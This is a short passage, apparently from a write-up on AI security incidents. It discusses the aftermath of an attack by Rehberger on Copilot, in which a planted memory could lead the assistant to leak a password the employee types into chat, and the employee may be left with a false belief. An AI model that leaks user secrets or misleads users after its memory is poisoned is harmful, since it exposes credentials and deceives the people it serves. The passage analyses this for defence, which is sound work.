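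The company can change the password before it settles that question. But it has to deal with both harms, because a new password does not correct what the employee believes or remove a planted memory. After Rehberger's attack, for instance, Copilot could have leaked the new password as soon as the employee typed it into a chat.
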